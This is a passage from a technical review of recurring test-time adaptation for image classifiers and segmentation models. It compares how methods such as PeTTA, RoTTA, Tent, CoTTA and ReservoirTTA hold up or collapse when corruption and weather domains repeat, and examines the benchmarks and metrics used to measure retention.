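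Hoang and colleagues describe three methods, RMT, ROID and MECTA (a 2023 method designed to save memory), as stable but unable from the start to adapt to correlated labels. This is true of ROID and RMT on the two CIFAR tasks, but MECTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rises from 72.2% to 88.8%, so it is not stable there. On ImageNet-C, all three beat the source model on the first visit. MECTA collapses on the second visit, with an error of 82.8%, and levels off near 91%. RMT's error falls to 68.3% by visit 8, rises to 76.8% by visit 14 and ends at 74.7%, still below the source model's.

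### Stability

PeTTA's error falls during the first few visits and then barely changes. On CIFAR-10-C it stays between 22.3% and 23.0% from the second visit on. On ImageNet-C it drops from 65.3% to 59.1% by visit 4 and finishes at 60.2%. ROID is just as steady on ImageNet-C, at 62.3% to 62.7%, and has a lower error than PeTTA on the first visit.

Some methods have a flat error curve because they never change the model's weights or because they regularly reset them, which keeps changes from accumulating over the visits. LAME adjusts only the output probabilities, and its error on CIFAR-10-C is 31.1% on every visit. RDumb, which Hoang and colleagues implemented by resetting to the source model every 1,000 images, also keeps the error nearly constant. PeTTA's flat curve is more informative because PeTTA keeps updating its weights without ever resetting them.

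The best evidence for testing beyond one visit comes from Hoang and colleagues' ablation of PeTTA. As its features drift from the source model's, PeTTA strengthens a penalty on weight changes and updates the teacher more slowly. It also has an "anchor loss", which keeps the predicted probabilities close to the source model's. The table gives the error rate (%) on ImageNet-C with some of these parts removed.

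| Version | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 66.9 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| Fixed penalty only | 66.5 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
| Adaptive penalty only | 65.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Adaptive penalty and teacher updates | 64.8 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Adaptive penalty and anchor loss | 64.8 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Full PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 |

After one visit, all six versions are within 2.1 points of each other, and two of the reduced versions are ahead of the full method. By visit 5, three of the six are wrong on about 97% of the images, so a single pass would not have been enough to identify the stable version. All six share the same code, images and basic loss, so most of the doubts about settings that affect the other methods don't apply to this comparison.

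The experiment also shows that a penalty for leaving the source weights is not enough. The fixed penalty hardly delays the collapse on ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-C the final error is 57.0%, slightly worse than the 55.5% without a penalty. Constraining the predictions with the anchor loss works better. Used alone, it gives a mean error of 68.1% over twenty visits to ImageNet-C, compared with 92.9% for the fixed penalty alone.

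PeTTA needs extra information from the source data because it compares current features with the source averages for each class. Hoang and colleagues estimated these averages from clean test images. An operator would need either the averages or a set of unlabelled source images. When Hoang and colleagues used only a quarter of the clean images, the mean error on ImageNet-C rose only from 60.5% to 61.4%.

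*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the recurring setting by keeping a pool of models that specialise in different domains. It groups incoming images by style and sends each one to the matching model, so when a domain returns, its images can go to a model that has already adapted to it on earlier visits.

### When 20 visits are too few

Hoang and colleagues chose twenty visits because that was enough to see existing methods degrade. On CIFAR-10-C, however, twenty visits were too few to show clear degradation in TRIBE. It has the lowest error throughout, and its curve looks almost flat, with an arithmetic mean of 16.9% over the first ten visits and 18.2% over the last ten. When they doubled the run to 40 visits, or 6 million images, TRIBE clearly degraded, while PeTTA stayed level.

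A forecast from the first twenty visits would have missed this. Between visits 2 and 20, TRIBE's error rises by 0.08 points per visit. At that rate, it would take more than 300 further visits to reach the source model's 43.5% (our calculation). TRIBE's results on ImageNet-C show why straight-line forecasts are unreliable, because its error there climbed slowly for ten visits and then rose sharply.

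Warning signs in a short run can be small. TRIBE's error rises by 1.3 points from the first half of the run to the second, which is easy to dismiss, especially because its mean error over the twenty visits is lower than PeTTA's (17.5% against 22.8%).

There is a similar doubt about the reduced version of PeTTA that uses the adaptive penalty and the anchor loss. Its error on ImageNet-C stayed between 59.8% and 62.9% from visit 3 to visit 19, then jumped to 66.6% on visit 20. The jump may be a fluctuation or the start of a collapse, but the run ended too soon to tell.

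The full method's mean error was nearly the same over 40 visits as over 20. It rose from 22.8% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10-C, stayed at 35.1% on CIFAR-100-C, and rose from 60.5% to 61.0% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C figures imply a mean of about 61.5% over the last 20 visits if the error over the first 20 was unchanged. The rise on ImageNet-C is very small, but TRIBE's was also small at first. Hoang and colleagues say that their approach cannot guarantee an end to error accumulation.

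### Shuffling the corruptions

The fixed order of the corruptions could by itself cause the decline. Impulse noise always comes just before motion blur, for example, and an unlucky sequence might do the same damage on every visit. To check, Hoang and colleagues shuffled the fifteen corruptions at the start of each visit and repeated the test with three random seeds on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

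RoTTA collapsed in much the same way in every case, and PeTTA remained stable. In the fixed order, fourteen other corruptions separate consecutive appearances of the same one. With shuffling, that number varies from 0 to 28 (by calculation), so the collapse does not depend on a regular cycle.

The check covers only these two methods, and every corruption still returns once per visit with the same images. It rules out the fixed order as the explanation for RoTTA's collapse, but not the repeated images or the correlated labels.

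### Which classes merge

To see how a collapsed model behaves, Hoang and colleagues recorded how often RoTTA predicted each class on CIFAR-10-C. Its predictions gradually concentrated on a few classes. By visit 20, the confusion matrix, which counts the predictions for each true class, showed that RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane".

RoTTA met the two definitions of collapse at different times. Its accuracy fell below the source model's well before its predictions narrowed to a handful of classes. The ten classes are equally common, so each can contribute at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. When RoTTA fell below the source model on visit 7, its accuracy was still 53.8%, so it must have been predicting at least six classes. Even its 29.7% accuracy on visit 20 requires at least three.

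Hoang and colleagues conclude that the collapse is to some extent predictable before adaptation begins. They averaged the source model's features for each class and measured how similar these averages were. Classes with similar averages were more likely to merge, which agrees with their analysis of a two-class toy model.

An operator can therefore use the source model to identify in advance which distinctions are most at risk. A collapsed model's answers can also still look partly sensible. A model that labels a horse as a deer still separates animals from vehicles, so a casual check of its predictions might not reveal how many classes it has lost.

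## Repeated weather in driving scenes: Cityscapes to ACDC

Repeating domains in a test stream predates recurring TTA. In the 2022 CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues ran a model trained on clear-weather street scenes through fog, night, rain and snow ten times without a full reset. They wanted to imitate a car that returns to similar conditions and to see whether the benefits of adaptation last.

The model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of city streets. The test photographs come from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset, whose fog and snow are real, unlike those in ImageNet-C.

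### Scoring every pixel

The task is semantic segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Cityscapes and ACDC share 19 classes, such as road, car and person. The usual score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), and higher is better. For one class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels the model correctly gives to the class, FP the number it wrongly gives to it, and FN the number of that class's pixels it misses. The mIoU is the average over the classes. Here is an invented image of 100 pixels with three classes.

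| True class | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (80 pixels) | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Car (15 pixels) | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Person (5 pixels) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The IoU is 78/87 = 90% for road, 12/17 = 71% for car and 1/5 = 20% for person, so the mIoU is 60%, although 91% of the pixels are right. If the model also labelled the one correct person pixel as road, pixel accuracy would drop by one point and mIoU by seven. Losing a small class therefore lowers mIoU much more than pixel accuracy. With 19 classes the effect is weaker, and losing a class with an IoU of 40% lowers mIoU by about two points.

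### Few photographs, many updates

Wang and colleagues used 400 photographs from each of the four conditions, which makes 1,600 per round and 16,000 over the ten rounds. That is about 2% as many images as CIN-C and 0.2% as many as a CCC run.

The batch size is 1, so at one step per photograph the model takes 16,000 steps, more than on CIN-C. Wang and colleagues reduced the learning rate to an eighth of the network's default because of the small batch, which makes each step smaller. But a photograph still has 518,400 pixels at the reduced resolution of 960 × 540, and each update uses predictions from across the whole scene.

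The number of rounds alone is a poor guide to either quantity. *CONTRAST* (2024), which adapts several source models at once, repeated the ACDC conditions for five rounds, but each visit to a condition lasted only five batches of 16 images, for a total of 100 batches. The table compares the streams, counting one step per batch.

| Test | Images shown | Batch size | Adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
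| ACDC, five rounds in *CONTRAST* | 1,600 | 16 | 100 |
| ACDC, ten rounds in the CoTTA paper | 16,000 | 1 | 16,000 |
| CIN-C | 750,000 | 64 | about 11,700 |
| Recurring ImageNet-C, 20 visits | 1.5 million | 64 | about 23,400 |
| CCC, one run | 7.5 million | 64 | about 117,000 |

### Round by round

The CoTTA paper uses SegFormer-B5, a transformer built for segmentation. The table gives its mIoU in per cent. The mean for each round is an arithmetic mean.

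| Method and round | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, every round | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Batch-norm adaptation, every round shown | 62.3 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent, round 1 | 69.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Tent, round 4 | 66.5 | 36.3 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Tent, round 7 | 64.2 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| Tent, round 10 | 61.8 | 29.8 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
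| CoTTA, round 1 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| CoTTA, round 4 | 70.9 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| CoTTA, round 7 | 70.9 | 41.0 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| CoTTA, round 10 | 70.8 | 41.0 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 58.6 |

After one round, Tent's mean is within 0.1 points of the source model's, and the damage appears only with repetition. *Test-Time Training for Semantic Segmentation with Output Contrastive Loss* (2023) lists Tent's scores for all ten rounds, and they match the CoTTA paper's wherever the two overlap. Tent loses between 0.7 and 1.1 points in every round, 8.8 points in total. If collapse is defined by mIoU instead of accuracy, Tent has clearly collapsed by round 2, when its mean is 55.9%. Its score in rain stays above the source model's for two rounds, longer than in any other condition.

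This decline is milder and much steadier than those on the recurring ImageNet-C stream, where the errors of RoTTA and TRIBE jumped within one or two visits. After ten rounds, Tent's score was 84% of the source model's, but it was still falling by almost a point per round when the test ended.

Wang and colleagues write that batch-norm adaptation and Tent both deteriorate over time here, but batch-norm adaptation has identical scores in every round they show and is worse than the source model from the start. They attribute the poor results partly to the design of SegFormer, which has only one batch-normalisation layer and mostly normalises each image separately elsewhere. This explains why new batch statistics bring no benefit, but not why Tent gets worse from round to round. Tent's first score on fog is 69.0%, close to the source model's and well above batch-norm adaptation's 62.3%, so the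 weight updates probably cause its later losses.

*Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) found a similar drop in accuracy with a convolutional network, a small DeepLab model with a ResNet-18 backbone. This model was also tested on the four conditions ten times, but with night last instead of second. Tent averaged 14.7% mIoU when its weights carried over and 17.1% in an "online" version, which presumably restarts at each change of weather, as the "online" version in the CoTTA paper does. Both scores are far below SegFormer's, so only the direction of the effect can be compared between the two sets of results.

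CoTTA's mean is 1.9 points above the source model's throughout. CoTTA gains least at night, where the source model is weakest and better pseudo-labels would be most useful.

### Later runs of the test

In 2025, Vray and colleagues ran the ten rounds again to test ReservoirTTA, their add-on that keeps separate models for different domains. They also compared BECoTTA, a 2024 method that blends small expert modules, with a combination of ReservoirTTA and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The table gives mIoU in per cent, with means again calculated from the four conditions.

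| Method | Mean, round 1 | Mean, round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 | Rain, round 1 | Rain, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Tent | 56.7 | 52.0 | 40.2 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Tent + ReservoirTTA | 56.7 | 54.7 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 59.9 | 58.0 |
| CoTTA | 58.9 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| CoTTA + ReservoirTTA | 59.7 | 59.4 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
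| BECoTTA | 59.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| LoRA + ReservoirTTA | 59.9 | 60.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |

Tent declines again, but only about half as fast as in the CoTTA paper. Vray and colleagues trained only the normalisation scales and shifts in the network's backbone, which may account for the difference. Adding ReservoirTTA more than halves Tent's decline, but the combination still finishes two points below the source model.

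CoTTA's mean score stays nearly constant, but its score on rain rises while its score at night falls, and by round 10 the night score is below the source model's. Vray and colleagues had switched off CoTTA's random resets to make the runs reproducible. With the resets, the original version's night score fell by only 0.2 points. This is consistent with the resets protecting the model on its hardest condition, but the two versions also train different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the resets.

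Vray and colleagues conclude that Tent, CoTTA and BECoTTA all lose mIoU when a condition recurs, but this is too sweeping for CoTTA and BECoTTA. Both improve on rain, and BECoTTA's mean mIoU is 0.4 points higher in the last round than in the first.

Other papers have shortened the test. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses three rounds. Tent's average is 1.0 point below the source model's over three rounds, but 4.4 points below over ten. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) also uses three rounds, in which its method scores 61.7%, 61.8% and 62.1%. The paper presents this as evidence of long-term adaptation, but a run of about 4,800 photographs is short to support that claim. The method also uses a few synthetic street scenes with pixel labels, which gives it information that Tent and CoTTA lack.

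The 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues reports only averages over ten rounds, which cannot show a trend. Its averages are 54.2% for Tent and 59.3% for CoTTA, compared with 52.3% and 58.6% in the original CoTTA paper.

Repetition can make segmentation fail much faster than it did in the ACDC test. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) adapted a model that matches parts of an image to class names given as text. The model went five times through Cityscapes-C, which applies the fifteen artificial corruptions to Cityscapes photographs. Tent collapsed by the second or third pass and never recovered, while the paper's two methods outperformed the source model on all five passes. The network and the corruptions both differ from those in the ACDC test, so it is unclear which made Tent fail sooner.

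### The same photographs ten times

The source model's scores in the CoTTA paper are identical in every round, as expected if the same 1,600 photographs return each time. *CONTRAST* states that it repeats the same test images. Repeating the images makes the rounds easy to compare, as in recurring TTA.

It also means the model has already trained on its own predictions for every photograph in the test from round 2 onwards. It has no labels, so it cannot memorise the right answers. But CoTTA's pseudo-labels for uncertain images are averages of predictions on resized and flipped copies, and these may correct some pixels the model first got wrong. When a photograph returns, the model may do better on it without improving on rain in general. A car driving through new streets would get only the general improvement.

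First-round scores avoid this problem. CoTTA achieves its entire gain over the source model in round 1, so the gain doesn't depend on seeing the same photographs twice.

Claims that a method keeps improving are harder to support when the images repeat. In *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), the new method's mean mIoU rises over the first few rounds, which the paper attributes to the method's ability to extract reliable information from the unlabelled stream. *Hybrid-TTA* (2024) reports a large improvement in the first couple of rounds and attributes it to a component that tends to choose full tuning of the network early, when the gap between training and test conditions is widest. Both explanations are plausible, but the models were also seeing the same photographs again, and familiarity with them could produce the same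 rise in scores.

Holding some photographs back would help separate the two. ACDC has 4,006 photographs, according to *Few Clicks Suffice* (2023), and the ten-round test uses 1,600 of them. A model could adapt to half the rain photographs in one round and be scored on the other half in the next. If its scores rose as much on new photographs as on familiar ones, it would have learned something about rain.

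Tent's score falls by about one point per round, which shows that its updates do harm. But that rate may not apply to a real drive. Tent may reinforce the same mistakes each time it sees a photograph again, so its score might fall less on a stream of new ones.

Wang and colleagues also leave clear weather out of the repeated conditions, even though they repeat them partly to measure forgetting. The test can therefore show whether a model still handles fog after adapting to snow, but not whether it still handles clear weather.

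### Why CoTTA looked safe

Hoang and colleagues argue that a single pass through the domains may fail to reveal degradation, and they cite the CoTTA paper as a study that made only one. The paper did make only one pass in its standard classification tests, but it ran ten rounds on ACDC. A better objection is that those ten rounds were too gentle to expose CoTTA's weakness.

Results on other streams support this. CoTTA failed on its first visit to the recurring CIFAR-10-C stream, where labels are correlated and each batch holds few classes. That problem hardly arises in ACDC, because almost any street photograph contains several classes. Correlated labels are not the only cause of failure, however. In classification runs by Vray and colleagues, CoTTA started well, but its error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 35.1% to 65.5% over twenty visits. They changed CoTTA here too, training only the normalisation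 scales and shifts, so these runs do not prove that the original would have failed in the same way.

The ACDC scores support only the claim that CoTTA, with its random resets, stayed stable for 16,000 small updates on one network and 1,600 photographs. Wang and colleagues say only that the improvement is "largely maintained" over "a relatively long term". The evidence against Tent is stronger, because its scores fell in two separate implementations on SegFormer, and neither decline would have shown up in a one-round test.

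## Returning domains as a test of retained adaptation

A stream that repeats its domains can be used to test whether a model retains what it learned, as well as whether its error rises. Hoang and colleagues designed their recurring stream to examine the accumulation of errors, and a model passes that test if its error on a domain such as fog stays level. A model that learned something useful about fog and kept it should have lower error when fog returns than it had the first time.

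### First visits and later visits

The simplest measure of retention is the fall in a model's mean error on a domain between the first visit and a later one. Another is recovery time, the number of adaptation steps the model needs after a domain returns to reach the error it had at the end of the previous visit. Lim and colleagues used a similar count to measure how long RDumb takes to recover from a reset.

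Suppose fog lasts for 100 steps per visit (all figures are invented). On the first visit, the error starts at 70%, falls steadily to 50% over 40 steps and stays there, so the mean is 54%. A model that has kept none of its gain repeats the same 40-step fall on the second visit and again averages 54%. A model that has kept half of its gain starts at 60%, needs only 20 steps to reach 50%, and averages 51%.

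The second model recovers twice as fast, but its mean error is only 3 points lower. With 1,000 steps per visit, the means would be 50.4% and 50.1%, a difference that is easy to miss. Mean error therefore reflects retention most clearly when visits are short.

Neither measure proves that the model remembered fog, because it may have become better at all corrupted images in the meantime. A good control would be a copy of the model that had adapted for just as long, but only on the other domains. If both copies did equally well when fog returned, the first visit to fog had given the model no lasting benefit specific to fog.

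### Continual Repeated Shifts

Zhao, Ding and colleagues built the Continual Repeated Shifts (CRS) benchmark to measure forgetting, and describe it in *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. Its domains are four datasets related to ImageNet:

- ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs similar to the original ones;
- ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong;
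- ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions;
- ImageNet-S, sketches.

The four domains appear three times in a fixed order. The text lists that order as V2, A, R, S, but the results tables put S before R. ImageNet+ repeats the same datasets in every round, while ImageNet++ uses different subsets of them each time, making twelve stretches. If the subsets don't overlap, a model cannot do better on ImageNet++ just because it has seen the same images before.

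The benchmark's measure, Repeat Forget (RF), is the mean error in the final round minus the mean error in the first. A positive value is meant to indicate forgetting.

Zhao and colleagues tested a ViT-Base transformer without adaptation, with CoTTA, with ViDA and with their own method. The paper's printed means do not always match the errors for the four domains, and some RF values do not match the printed means. For example, ViDA's mean on ImageNet+ rises from 47.0% to 55.8%, but the paper gives its RF as +5.0. The table below therefore gives unweighted arithmetic means of the four domain errors, in per cent.

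| Version | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change from round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet+ | Source model | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| | CoTTA | 51.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | −1.2 |
| | ViDA | 47.0 | 51.1 | 53.0 | +6.0 |
| | Zhao and colleagues' method | 46.6 | 44.2 | 43.4 | −3.2 |
| ImageNet++ | Source model | 47.5 | 44.5 | 45.7 | −1.8 |
| | CoTTA | 47.4 | 44.2 | 44.6 | −2.8 |
| | ViDA | 42.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | +0.7 |
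| | Zhao and colleagues' method | 42.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 | −5.8 |

On ImageNet++, the unadapted source model improves by 1.8 points because the V2 subsets in the later rounds are easier, with source errors of 27.1%, 15.8% and 19.7%. After subtracting the source model's change, the new method improves by 4.0 points and CoTTA by 1.1, while ViDA gets about 2.5 points worse.

ViDA's rise in error on ImageNet+ comes mostly from sketches, where its error goes from 51.5% to 67.9%. The source model's error on sketches is 58.4%. If ViDA had only forgotten what it learned about sketches, its error should have returned to about that level. It ended 9.5 points higher, so later updates must also have degraded the ability it started with. RF counts both losses as forgetting.

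The measure also favours methods that adapt slowly. A method that adapts fully on the first visit cannot improve on later visits, so its RF can be zero at best. CoTTA has a negative RF on ImageNet+, but its error in the final round is still higher than ViDA's in the first.

The new method's results on sketches and renditions are more convincing. On ImageNet++, its error falls from 53.2% to 48.5% on sketches and from 40.3% to 32.5% on renditions, while the source model's error on both hardly changes. The pictures differ between rounds, so the method seems to have kept something that applies to new drawings. The improvement could still be general progress on drawings, since sketches and renditions are similar and training on either may help with the other.

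### A separate module for each domain

Zhao and colleagues' method adds small trainable modules to the transformer. Each module is a mixture of experts, which means several small networks whose outputs a router weights and adds together. One module processes every image. The method also creates a module for each domain it detects. For features Z from an image in domain i, the output is

Z + λ S(Z) + (1 − λ) Dᵢ(Z),

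where S is the shared module, Dᵢ the domain's own module, and λ a fixed number between 0 and 1. While the stream shows photographs, updates go to other modules, so the sketch module should be unchanged when sketches return.

To recognise a domain, the method converts the images to greyscale and applies a Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail. It averages the coarse patterns over the batch and measures the distance from the result to a stored average for each known domain. This distance accounts for how much each domain's images vary. If no known domain is close enough, the method starts a new module.

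On ImageNet+, the mean error is 49.7% with only the shared module, 46.3% with only the domain modules and 44.5% with both. The domain modules alone also have a lower error than the shared module alone on a single pass through ImageNet-C, where each corruption appears just once (41.3% against 43.1%). Part of their advantage must therefore come from something other than remembering a domain until it returns, perhaps from preventing updates made on one corruption from affecting the next.

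Recognising the domain matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues sent ImageNet-C batches to random domain modules, the error rose from 40.2% to 46.6%, worse than with no domain modules. But the detector does not need to separate every corruption. It found only seven domains among the fifteen corruptions, and giving the method the true boundaries lowered the error by just half a percentage point.

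### How ReservoirTTA recognises a domain

ReservoirTTA also keeps domains apart, but it is an add-on that works with existing adaptation methods. Vray and colleagues tested it on streams with twenty visits to fifteen corruptions. The corruptions return in the same order each time in the version they call recurring CSC, and in an unpredictable order in recurring CDC. They also tested it on CCC.

The add-on stores several sets of weights, limited to those that the underlying method trains. For each batch, it works as follows:

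1. A fixed VGG-19, an older image network, processes the batch. The logarithm of the variance of each feature in its early layers gives a "style vector", which reflects textures and contrast more than objects.
2. The add-on compares this vector with the centres of the style clusters found so far. If the nearest centre is too far away, it starts a new cluster and a new set of weights, copied from the stored set whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied.
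3. The adaptation method updates only the weights that belong to the nearest cluster.
4. The model predicts with an average of all the stored sets, in which closer clusters count for more.

The share of cluster k in that average is

qₖ = exp(−dₖ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/√D),

where dₖ is the distance to its centre and D is the length of the style vector. If the scaled distances dₖ/√D to the fog, snow and noise clusters were 0.5, 3 and 4 (invented figures), the fog weights would get a share of 90%, snow 7% and noise 3%. When fog returns after a long absence, its weights again dominate the average, and adaptation continues from where it stopped.

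The add-on derives its threshold for a new cluster from a chosen quantile of the distances between source images' style vectors, so it needs some source images but no labels. In one pass through CIFAR-100-C, the median produced more than 100 domains, quantiles of 0.99 and 0.999 produced 17 and 14, and the maximum produced nine, merging several types of blur and noise.

An accurate count of domains may not be essential. CoLA, another method that stores knowledge by domain, had detected 160 domains on CIFAR-100-C after twenty visits. Yet on ImageNet-C with a transformer, the error of ETA combined with CoLA fell from 41.0% to 33.8%, while ETA alone got worse.

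### What happens when corruptions return

The table gives the error in per cent on the fixed-order streams. A plus sign means the method used ReservoirTTA. The networks are convolutional.

| Dataset | Method | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| | EATA + | 17.5 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | EATA | 30.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
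| | EATA + | 30.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet-C | EATA | 57.5 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| | EATA + | 58.0 | 54.3 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| | ROID | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| | ROID + | 56.4 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 52.1 |

On the first visit, the add-on makes almost no difference or slightly raises the error. It lowers the error once the corruptions return, as expected if the stored weights are responsible. On CIFAR-100-C, about two thirds of EATA's total improvement with the add-on comes at the second visit (arithmetic). EATA alone barely improves on the same repeated images, so repetition by itself cannot explain the gain.

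When the corruptions return in an unpredictable order, EATA with the add-on ends at 28.4% on CIFAR-100-C and 51.8% on ImageNet-C.

Storing weights doesn't make a bad update harmless, because each stored set can deteriorate through its own updates. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, the add-on lowers the error on visit 20 from 99.0% to 44.0%, still above its 38.1% on the first visit. Vray and colleagues conclude that the underlying method also needs safeguards.

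They also tested differences in artistic style. On DomainNet-126 and on PACS, which has seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained a model on one style and then tested it on the other three in a cycle repeated twenty times. Adding ReservoirTTA to EATA lowered the mean error by 0.79 points on DomainNet-126 and 0.70 on PACS, compared with 3.8 on ImageNet-C. One possible reason for the smaller gains is that a sketch differs from a photograph in shape and detail, which the trained normalisation weights may be less able to correct than a change in noise or contrast.

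On CCC, the results depend on the network and the method. With ViT-B-16 and ETA, the add-on raises the error by 1.4 points over the first 6,700 steps but lowers it by 2.3 points, to 38.5%, towards the end of an 80,000-step run. This is consistent with stored weights becoming useful as corruptions return. With ResNet-50 and ROID, it is unclear whether the add-on helps. ROID alone has an error of 58.8% towards the end, compared with 58.4% in one table and 59.3% in another when the add-on is used, although both tables seem to use the same default version of it.

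### What the stability bound assumes

Vray and colleagues support their design with a bound on the probability that a model leaves the region of weights in which it works. Let θ* be the best weights for a domain, θ₀ the source weights, θₜ the weights after t steps, and β the distance from θ* beyond which the model fails. Then

P(‖θₜ − θ*‖ > β) ≤ Var(θₜ) / (β − ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)².

The variance describes how much the weights would differ between runs with different random batches. The bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average.

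Each update adds some variance, so without a safeguard the total variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. ROID limits this growth by blending the adapted weights with the source weights. If each blend takes a share α from the adapted weights and 1 − α from the source weights, the variance levels off at α²/(1 − α²) times the amount that one step adds. For α = 0.99 this factor is about 49, so the variance never exceeds what a model without blending reaches after about 49 steps.

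As an invented example, suppose β is 5, the source weights are at a distance of 3 from θ*, and each step adds a variance of 0.02. With α = 0.99, the variance levels off at 0.985, and the probability of failure at a given step is at most 0.985/4, or about 25%. Without the safeguard, the variance reaches 4 after 200 steps, so the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits the probability of failure.

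The derivation assumes that the source model starts inside the working region and that the randomness in different updates is independent. Correlated labels and repeated images can violate independence. Most importantly, the derivation assumes that adaptation moves the weights closer to θ* on average. This excludes the failure in which confident mistakes keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction. A model can have low variance and still fail this way, because every run would drift to the same bad weights.

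Vray and colleagues use the bound to explain why long runs end in collapse, but an upper limit on a probability can rise while the probability stays low. The bound also applies to one step at a time, so it does not limit the chance that a model fails at some point during a long run. Because it covers only one model on one domain, only the experiments provide evidence on whether ReservoirTTA will recall the right weights and whether those weights will be better than before.

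### Scores that look like memory

Stable error across repeated visits to a domain does not show that a model has retained anything. Vray and colleagues built a version of RDumb that returns to the source model whenever the style detector reports a new domain. It loses everything it learned about fog before fog returns, yet its error on CIFAR-100-C is 31.1% on the first visit and 31.2% on the twentieth. EATA with stored weights has a lower error, by 0.55 points on the first visit and 2.81 on the last. The 2.26-point increase in this gap is a better estimate of what storage contributes than the full final gap, because it excludes the difference that existed before any domain returned.

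Comparing only two visits can be misleading, as ordinary RDumb shows. With batches of 200 images, a visit to CIFAR-100-C takes 750 steps, and RDumb resets every 1,000, so the two schedules line up every 3,000 steps, or four visits. RDumb's errors on the first four visits are 32.0%, 31.5%, 32.3% and 32.9%, and this pattern then repeats to within 0.2 points. The published increase of 0.9 points from visit 1 to visit 20 could be mistaken for a slow decline in performance because the two visits fall at different points in the cycle. Visit 17, which starts just after a reset like visit 1, is only 0.2 points worse than visit 1.

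A falling error may also come from slow learning in a single shared model. Lim and colleagues ran several methods twenty times through a few corruptions on which the source model's accuracy is only 3.1%. RMT, which stores no separate weights for each domain, improved from 27.6% to 42.1% accuracy, and a version without source data reached 39.8%. A method combined with ReservoirTTA, which does store separate weights, improved less, from 31.5% to 37.1%, with nearly all of the gain at the second visit. These corruptions may be similar enough for one set of weights to suit them all.

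In the same test, RoTTA's accuracy rose from 12.5% on the first visit to 21.9% by the seventh, then fell to 13.0% on the last, so comparing only the first and last visits would hide both the gain and the loss.

### Clean boundaries and repeated images

Recurring corruption streams suit methods that store weights by domain. Each corruption arrives in a block at one severity, so almost every batch clearly belongs to one cluster. Vray and colleagues allow sixteen stored sets of weights, exactly enough for the fifteen corruptions and the source domain. On CIFAR-100-C, error stopped falling at about that number. An operator, however, would not know in advance how many kinds of weather and camera fault to expect.

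ReservoirTTA helps less when corruptions change gradually. When each CIFAR-100-C corruption rose from severity 1 to 5 and fell again over twenty rounds, EATA's mean error was 25.4%, and ReservoirTTA lowered it by 0.35 points, compared with 1.9 points when the changes were abrupt. Storing up to 64 sets of weights instead of 16 gained only another 0.1 points, so limited storage is not the main reason for the smaller gain. The milder severities leave less error to correct, which may explain some of the difference, but the gain is less than a fifth as large, so they probably don't explain all of it.

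Correlated labels are also a problem because a batch of mostly one class can shift the style vector. The detector may then signal a change in weather when only the objects have changed. Vray and colleagues add RoTTA's class-balanced memory for such streams, which means the add-on's standard detector is not enough there.

The repeated images are harder to rule out as an explanation. By the twentieth visit, the weights for fog have trained on the same foggy images nineteen times, with almost no updates from other corruptions in between. They could fit those images better than EATA's single set of weights, even though both methods have processed them equally often. ImageNet++ avoids this repetition if its subsets are separate, but it has only three rounds, and its V2 subsets differ in difficulty.

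Holding back half the images of each corruption, as suggested for the ACDC photographs, would show whether the stored weights suit fog in general or only the foggy images used for adaptation. Scoring the first new foggy batch before any update would also keep fast relearning from being mistaken for memory.

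## Which features of a stream bring on collapse

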